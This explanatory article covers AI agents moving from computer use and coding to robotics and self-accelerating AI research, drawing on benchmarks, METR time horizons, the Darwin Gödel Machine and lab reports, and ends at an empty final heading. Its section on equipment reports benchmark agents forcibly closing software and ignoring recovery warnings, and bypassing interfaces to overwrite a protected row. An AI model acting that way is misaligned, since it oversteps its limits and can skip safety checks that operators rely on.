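# From AI that uses computers and writes code to AI that operates robots and machinery

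## What is the proposed route from screens to machines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far done most of its work inside computers. Current forecasts centre on large language models, neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and images and can now answer questions, operate ordinary software and write programs. Many forecasters expect AI to master digital work first. Its programming skill would then speed up AI research, the resulting better models would learn to run robots and other machines, and those machines would help build more machines. The largest predicted effects come at the end of this sequence, because software alone cannot mine ore or assemble a motor.

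### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text or images and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop where it receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives the result, repeating until it stops. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, explains the loop using the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop.

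The model receives the user's request and a list of permitted actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling and typing. It cannot click anything itself, so it returns a short piece of structured text that names an action and, for a click, gives a position in pixels. In the guide's example, the model returns a click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top, to open the web browser. Ordinary software reads this text, performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. The next reply might contain a click on the search bar and the words to type there. The loop ends when a reply contains no further action, or after a preset number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle in five steps and gives form-filling as a typical use.

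Engineers call the software around the model its harness. The harness supplies the model's observations, tools and memory, and carries out its actions. Changing the harness in effect turns the model into a different agent. With a text editor and a command line instead of a mouse, the model becomes a coding agent, which can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the fault.

The loop lets an agent recover from mistakes if it notices them. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. It advises programmers to tell Claude to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step succeeded.

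The same loop could operate a robot, with cameras in place of the screenshot and motors in place of the mouse. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, on tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then replied with seven numbers that specified the hand's next motion. It was not given the plate's coordinates, so it had to find the plate in the images, move the hand there, line up the gripper, grasp, carry and release. An error at any stage could ruin the attempt, though the model could usually correct it.

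The two versions differ most in timing. A dialog box stays open while the model computes its next click, but a robot that has begun to fall keeps falling. The delay between an observation and the resulting action, called latency, therefore matters more for a robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would have to issue roughly 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints in real time. The language models they tested issued about one every two and a half to five seconds, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model computed, which makes their results for direct joint control close to a best case. The pause inflates results much less for an arm bolted to a table, because it can't lose its balance.

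A common way around the delay is to leave fast control to a policy, the rule or neural network that turns a robot's observations into its next movements. In another of these experiments, the language model steered a four-legged robot by sending only speeds (forward, sideways and turning), while a ready-made walking policy controlled the legs. A much more ambitious kind of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA), learns from robot data to map camera images and a written instruction directly to movements.

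### Four claims

The route combines four claims, which have different defenders and rest on different kinds of evidence.

1. AI learns digital work first, because its data are plentiful and its tests are cheap. Davidson and Hadshar defend this order in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, reaches a similar order from a comparison of AI with the brain.
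2. AI that writes code speeds up AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that it could do so dramatically.
3. The resulting models can operate machines. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks language models could soon be quite competent at using a robot as one more tool.
4. Machines then help to build more machines. Davidson and Hadshar defend this claim too, and expect AI-directed human labour to come first, autonomous robot factories next and nanotechnology last.

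Any one of these can fail while the others hold, so it helps to see what each depends on.

The first claim rests partly on the availability of data. Office work leaves documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather, as Forethought points out. Erdil expects early automation of software engineering partly because programmers have left an enormous stock of finished work on sites such as GitHub. The other reason is that digital work can provide faster feedback. A computer can often run a program's tests in seconds, but testing whether a robot can load a dishwasher requires physical equipment. However, plenty of digital work has no quick test either. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, gives the example of law, where an AI system cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which of them were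 good, in the way that a chess program learns from millions of games. The claim is therefore better supported for programming than for digital work as a whole.

The weak form of the second claim is that coding agents make researchers more productive, as compilers and search engines did. The strong form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research in turn. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who advocate this route, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, many times in succession. If a first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but those successors manage only a one-and-a-half-fold improvement, the acceleration soon fades. They put the chance that such a loop would produce accelerating progress at roughly even.

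MacAskill and Moorhouse name control and cost as the two main barriers to dextrous, autonomous machines, and they regard control as a problem that better algorithms and larger AI models can solve. If they are right, advances in AI research under the second claim would directly support the third. If control depends instead on physical experience that nobody has recorded, better software will help less. The third claim could also hold on its own. Human researchers could produce models that operate robots well without any self-improving loop, and robots could become capable through specially trained policies even if general-purpose language models control them poorly. Isola himself lists latency and reliability as remaining limits, though he suspects that engineers can overcome them.

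The fourth claim depends on mass production and price as well as on capable robots. A software company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but Forethought expects years to pass between the first perfect humanoid robot and the millionth. Factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train. Whether the robots are worth building also depends as much on their price as on their skill. Davidson and Hadshar describe their note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

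A reader who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the complete route about a 41% chance. The same reader should think it more likely that robots will someday build robots, because that could also happen in other ways, such as human researchers doing the work that the second claim assigns to AI.

### Moravec's paradox

The idea that machines might master thinking before movement is much older than language models. In *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, yet it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Other researchers came to call this Moravec's paradox. The standard example is chess, where choosing a move that beats a grandmaster proved easier to automate than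 picking up the piece and placing it on the right square.

His reason for it was evolutionary. He argued that the large sensory and motor regions of the human brain encode a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top that works only because these older regions support it. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, too recent for people to have become good at it. People therefore misjudge how difficult each kind of task is. Walking across a room feels effortless because evolution has refined the skill so thoroughly. Algebra feels hard because people are bad at it, which also makes human performance easier for a machine to match.

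Moravec's paradox concerns the order in which machines achieve abilities, and he did not conclude that movement was beyond them. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best computer-controlled robots of the time to simple invertebrates and thought that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the following decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible.

Erdil accepts the core of the explanation but thinks a skill's age alone is not enough. Basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered enough for survival and reproduction to be under strong natural selection. He also revises the account of what evolution stored. The genome is far too small to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution must have shaped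 the design of the learner (its architecture, learning rules and instincts) and left the details to be learned in each lifetime. AI developers can make up for a worse learning method by using far more data than any person sees, where such data exist. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

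Narayanan rejects the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it and that the familiar examples come from a biased sample. Researchers aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or in most tasks that are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold whether or not it is true of tasks in general. He also offers object recognition in images as a counterexample. It was a standard example of a skill that machines lacked until deep learning on graphics chips sharply improved performance around 2012 and 2013, using scientific ideas that largely existed before Moravec's book came out.

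The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a way of predicting which ability comes next, and the vision example gives reason to doubt that robotics is safely distant. It weakens the route's first claim less, because that claim can rest on data and cheap tests rather than on evolution. Those reasons are also less permanent than evolutionary ones, since a company can pay people to record robot data and a good simulator can make some physical tests cheap.

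### Demonstration, reliability and deployment

Arguments about the route often go wrong because one person is talking about a demonstration and another about economical deployment. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, under conditions that somebody chose. Reliable performance means that the system succeeds at a known, high rate when starting conditions vary. Economical deployment means that using the system for real work costs less in total than the alternative, including the cost of installation, supervision and mistakes.

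The robot arm in the kitchen shows how far apart the first two can be. According to Berman and colleagues, a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training can, "on a good run", take a plate from a counter and set it on a stove. Yet when the models controlled the arm directly, the best one completed the full task in 5.5% of attempts, and many never completed it. One of the stronger models could balance a simulated four-legged robot with a program it had written, but once the researchers included starting positions with the robot on its back, the model failed every time to get it up. Newer models have appeared since those tests, and Isola finds their recent demos "tantalizing".

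Long tasks widen the gap between digital and physical work, because errors accumulate and digital ones are easier to recover from. If a job has twenty steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error in about 36% of attempts. An agent that checks its work can do better by repeating failed steps, but only where the failure leaves something to repeat. A program that crashes can be rerun in seconds, while a robot that breaks a plate can't retry with the same plate. A coding agent can therefore be worth using at a success rate that would make a kitchen robot useless.

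Even reliable machines can take decades to spread. Narayanan recalls that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that Waymo, the self-driving car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years before its cars became a common subject of political argument. IBM's question-answering system Watson never reached that stage, excelling in narrow demonstrations but failing in real settings that differed from its training. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that general-purpose robots could become much cheaper as production grows, as solar panels did, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

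The claims in the route require different levels of reliability. An AI system that often fails can still speed up research if researchers can easily discard its failures. Growth driven by machines that build machines needs robots that work dependably and repay their cost. If a robot needs a person standing beside it, human labour still limits output.

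## How well can AI operate a computer?

Operating ordinary software is the best-measured step between using computers and operating machinery. In August 2026, the strongest agents completed about 90% of a set of desktop tasks that typically take a person two minutes. On tasks that typically take a person more than an hour and a half, the best result on a public leaderboard in late November was 44%. Both figures matter for machinery because much industrial equipment already has a screen, a control program or both.

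### One step at the screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. In one task, an agent must submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. Suppose the agent has found the right account code in the company's guidelines and must now enter it.

The harness sends the model a screenshot. Some harnesses also send the page structure, a text list of the buttons, fields and labels that browsers and operating systems keep partly for screen readers. The structure gives exact names and positions but leaves out anything the programmer didn't label. The model uses these inputs to work out what state the form is in and choose an action, in this case a click in the account-code field.

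The model then has to turn that choice into a position on the screen, which researchers call grounding. A model can choose the right field and still miss it by a few pixels, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates with an early smartphone agent. Grounding has improved quickly. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

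The harness performs the click, waits (three seconds in Yuan and colleagues' tests) and takes another screenshot. The model should then check that it has selected the right field, type the code, and check that the field contains the code. Agents often skip this last check. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the form could still have wrong fields or missing documents.

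The delay between looking and acting causes trouble even on a desktop. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement that people close easily drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button and chooses the correct position, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

An agent can often avoid the screen by calling a program's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the program accepts from other software. The agent can then send ten values in one request instead of finding and filling ten fields. It can't click the wrong button, and a good API returns an explicit error when a value is wrong. However, many programs have no suitable API, and changing the underlying file directly may bypass rules that the on-screen form enforces.

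Yuan and colleagues compared two models on a purchase-order task. GPT-5.5, which spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, edited the spreadsheet's underlying text directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7, which divided its effort evenly between code and the screen, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a manager's approval. Each comparison rests on one run per model, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general. Some developers now let agents use both methods. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, combines clicks and keystrokes with typed system commands, and OSWorld-MCP is a benchmark for agents that must choose between operating the screen and calling tools directly.

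### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks in real desktop software, such as editing a document or changing a setting. Developers may leave out eight that need manual configuration, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site. The median task takes a person about two minutes. When the agent finishes, a program checks the computer and marks the task as a pass or a fail. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from 7 August, the best agent passed 90.2% of tasks. Claude Fable 5, working from the screen without the page structure or code, passed 86.0%.

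Those scores leave little room to measure further progress, and few jobs resemble two-minute tasks. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They involve desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including a bank, an email service and a team chat. New messages can arrive partway through and change what the agent should do. In some tasks, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

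Scoring also differs. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as entering the right amount in the right field. Full completion counts only tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint, while the partial score averages the credit earned across all tasks. If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent misses one, it earns about 96% partial credit and no credit for full completion.

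The best configuration in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, which works out to roughly $350 per fully completed task, not counting the time needed to check which tasks were completed.

Results have since improved a great deal. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, keeps an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 led it in late November with 44.3% full completion. In September, OpenAI announced a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra but gave no full-completion figure. Comparing that score with June's 20.6%, which measures full completion, would greatly overstate the improvement.

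| Model and date of report | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3, November 2026 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, November 2026 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |

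Small differences between these scores are not very informative. Snorkel AI lists a second result for Claude Opus 5 at the same maximum effort setting, with only 31.4% full completion and a 68.3% partial score, and does not explain the difference. OpenAI gives Opus 5 a partial score of 70.2% on the subset of tasks that need no internet connection. Anthropic's own figure is 75.4%, according to the website Tabbit, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading. The four partial scores for Opus 5 span more than nine points, so Astra's apparent 2.4-point lead over it in OpenAI's table is weak evidence that Astra uses computers better.

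The improvement in full completion is more convincing because even the lower Opus 5 result is about 50% higher than the June record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. Full completion is the more useful measure for anyone who wants to hand over a whole job, while a supervisor can use partial credit to estimate how much of the work might be left.

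Speed may be less of an obstacle than success rate. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests of workplace tasks

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work, with more than 1,000 tasks from specialists in 55 professional fields. Agents may use graphical software, code, files and the web, and graders compare the results with hidden reference answers. Yuan and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so it measures computer work in general more than the use of graphical interfaces. In Snorkel AI's November table for version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a pass rate of 46.9%, almost level with Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

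OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claims it leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points in partial credit on the same benchmark. IBTimes UK points out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that Astra's score covers 122 tasks while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's tasks in which a fallback model had taken over.

Other tests give similar results. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The best model on WorkplaceAgents, another benchmark on Snorkel AI's site, passes 21.2% of tasks on the first attempt. OS-Omni, published on 27 November, tests agents on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, phones and the web. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis,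 2026) reports significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks. The designers of these benchmarks chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, so the percentages don't measure the share of a job that AI can take over.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that doesn't depend so much on one benchmark's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks of very different lengths and recorded how often each model completed them. They then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

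chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish such a task in ten minutes, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person five minutes.

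*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The latest value well within the test's range is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic cites this figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

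*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers need plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% where there is little or no data, and modest changes in the statistical assumptions can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but somebody must pay skilled people to spend days on each one. METR also described its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. These uncertainties make it hard to tell whether horizons have kept doubling at the same pace since the spring.

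These horizons are for software work and do not apply equally to other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) compared several fields. Models then had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Their horizons for visual computer use, measured on OSWorld and a set of website tasks called WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR warned that the data for any single field were noisy.

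The computer-use figures are out of date because agents now pass most of the original OSWorld, but some of the gap between computer use and software tasks seems to remain. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Their 50% point, the task length at which they fully complete half of tasks, must therefore have been well under 45 minutes, at a time when software horizons had passed 12 hours. The comparison is rough because full completion on OSWorld 2.0 requires every checkpoint to be right. Opus 5 later reached 44%, which suggests that the 50% point has risen considerably, perhaps to around an hour.

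Yuan and colleagues also doubt that how long a task takes people is a good measure of how hard it is for agents. Of the tasks people can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Many of the hard ones involved moving content on the screen or checking an edited image or video.

### How errors add up, and what recovery changes

Agents do worse on long tasks partly because small errors accumulate. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, if errors are independent and it never corrects one. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task in 90% of attempts. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step, which would barely change the score on a test of single steps, therefore more than doubles the number of finished tasks.

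Taking one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, using an average of 318 actions per task. Running the same calculation backwards gives a success rate of about 99.4% per action, assuming every action matters equally. Completing 90% of such tasks would require about 99.97% per action, or roughly one-nineteenth as many errors.

An agent can also complete more long tasks by recovering from its errors. If the agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave lasting damage, and it completes 61% of the 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. These figures assume that repairs take no extra steps, cause no new errors and can always undo the damage. If a fifth of errors are permanent, such as sending an email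 to the wrong customer, an agent that repairs all the others completes at most 82% of the tasks.

Current agents do little to recover from their mistakes. Yuan and colleagues classified what models did throughout their attempts and found that each spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem but carried on with its original plan. Better checking and repair therefore look like an easier way to get agents through long tasks than near-perfect clicking, though the models in that analysis are now a generation old.

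Real errors are not independent. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 mostly failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a new message or guessed when they should have asked. One such mistake can spoil dozens of later steps, and an agent that repeats the work with the same wrong belief will fail again. Correlated errors can also make estimates from multiplying per-step success rates too pessimistic. If an agent is perfect on half of its 100-step tasks and 98% reliable per step on the others, its average per-step reliability is 99%. Multiplying that average over 100 steps predicts that it completes 37% of tasks, but it actually completes 57%.

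The harness may cause some of the forgetting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. These games are much tidier than office work, so the gain may not fully carry over. But the result shows that a low score can reflect poor memory tools as well as a weak model.

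### From office software to equipment

Many machines have their own software for the fast, precise part of the work. An operator might enter a temperature and a duration into a laboratory instrument, which then regulates its own heater. For an agent, setting up such a machine is much like filling in an expense form. Both involve reading instructions, finding the right fields, copying values from another document and noticing warnings. These skills should transfer fairly directly, especially where the machine has an API, and some industrial jobs consist almost entirely of this kind of work.

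The ability to check results carries over less well to machinery. In OSWorld 2.0, the finished form or file is the result, so an agent that inspects the computer carefully can in principle find every error. A control screen shows only what the sensors report, so it may show a valve as closed when it has jammed half open. To catch this, an agent needs a second source of evidence, such as a flow meter or a camera, and has to know when to check it.

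Habits that are annoying in an office become dangerous around machinery, because physical mistakes are harder to undo. When an unexpected prompt blocked one agent, it repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and on industrial equipment that interface may contain the safety checks. Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI reports that on its internal computer-use safety test, where lower is better, Astra scores 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.0%.

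Being good at clicking on a screen doesn't give an AI fast reactions or a sense of touch either. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine.

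Writing better control software, however, is a computer skill that can directly help a physical machine. Laurente-Ticong also reports a separate experiment with real robot arms, in which the company Robocurve used OpenAI's Codex to build new control tools for Astra. These let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new model response before each one. With the original controls, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With the new tools, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell to 4 minutes.

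## Does AI that writes code speed up AI research?

Coding agents have made AI researchers more productive, but nobody has shown that AI progress now sustains its own acceleration. Surveys from 2026 put the productivity gain between 1.4-fold and fourfold, based on workers' own estimates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that even a fourfold gain would probably be too small to make the acceleration self-sustaining, though the result is sensitive to numbers that the laboratories don't publish.

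People use "self-improvement" to mean three different things. An agent can rewrite its own harness while the model inside stays the same. A search program can use a language model to find better algorithms, some of which make AI cheaper to train or run. And agents can do the research that produces the next model, including choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires agents to do that research.

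### Agents that rewrite their own harness

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will make it more successful. Nobody managed to build a practical one. Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

The system begins with a single coding agent, made of a fixed language model and a simple harness, and stores it in an archive. It then repeats a cycle:

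1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of tasks it has failed and edits the code of its own harness, for example by adding a better tool for changing files.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as the best one, because a change that helps little at first may become useful after several more changes.

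The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported bugs in real open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These gains came from ordinary engineering, such as editing files more precisely and generating several possible fixes before choosing one. The starting agent had only a command line and a basic file editor, so it had plenty of room for improvement.

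The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or maintained the archive. Its successors relax some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools during a job. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

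Harness improvements can matter a lot, as Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed, but they draw out abilities the model already has. If a model cannot recognise a subtle fault in a program, a better editing tool won't help it much, and each further round of rewriting will probably help less than the last.

### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its workflow. A person first supplies instructions, a working but unremarkable program, and an evaluator, which is software that scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve then takes programs from its database and uses language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. To avoid filling the database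 with near-copies of one early success, it can evolve several separate populations or preserve good programs of different lengths and complexity.

Novikov and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system, report that it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, 23% faster on the chips that train Google's Gemini models. That cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

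In both cases AI made AI cheaper, and the second shows why such gains can run out. If making the kernel 23% faster saves 1% of training time, the kernel must take up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that a kernel already running at half the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

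Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve widely in mathematics, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new constructions found with it. Outside groups have also built open versions. One of these, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on one company's private system.

Someone still has to write the evaluator, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The method also needs scores that take little time and computing power, because it has to test many candidates. Timing a kernel is quick, but testing whether a new model architecture is better can require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues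 therefore expect AI to speed up work such as making models cheaper to run before it speeds up the design of new architectures.

### What the laboratories report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its working software in May 2026. Each engineer was merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

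Both figures measure the volume of code, and an agent may write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 40. Faster coding also shifts the delay to other steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if programming took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast.

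Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research and development more broadly. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't used, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that work at AL4 rose from less than 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

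The index is a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models made the ratings and may be too generous, and office messages may not show who had the decisive idea. Even a perfectly accurate index would measure who does the work, not how quickly research advances. If staff give Claude hundreds of minor experiments that they would once have skipped, the AI-led share can rise much faster than useful output.

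OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so a system can meet this definition without being able to run a research project by itself.

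By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a hopeless approach count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI probably wouldn't give up so much scarce computing power for help it considered trivial.

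OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis also leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are common in research, so it may overstate how often agents succeed. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

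Some of the best evidence that agents help comes from the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power by then.

### How much faster is the research?

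In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, according to the company's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) gives good reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably weak evidence about current agents, but people may still misjudge their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall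 risk from automated research, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed it. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI automates all of it.

Better judgement would help researchers more than faster coding, but the evidence that AI can provide it is mixed. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than the researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Models also tend to do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but models solve few complex debugging problems. Trehan and Chopra (2026) made four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

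If agents were greatly speeding up research as a whole, models should be improving faster. In May 2026, Todd looked for such a change in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch AI dates the latest increase in the index's growth to early 2024, about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so coding agents can't have caused it. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress by much. Public scores can lag behind companies' progress, though, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes. The experts at the workshop it reports on disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is.

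### When improvement would feed on itself

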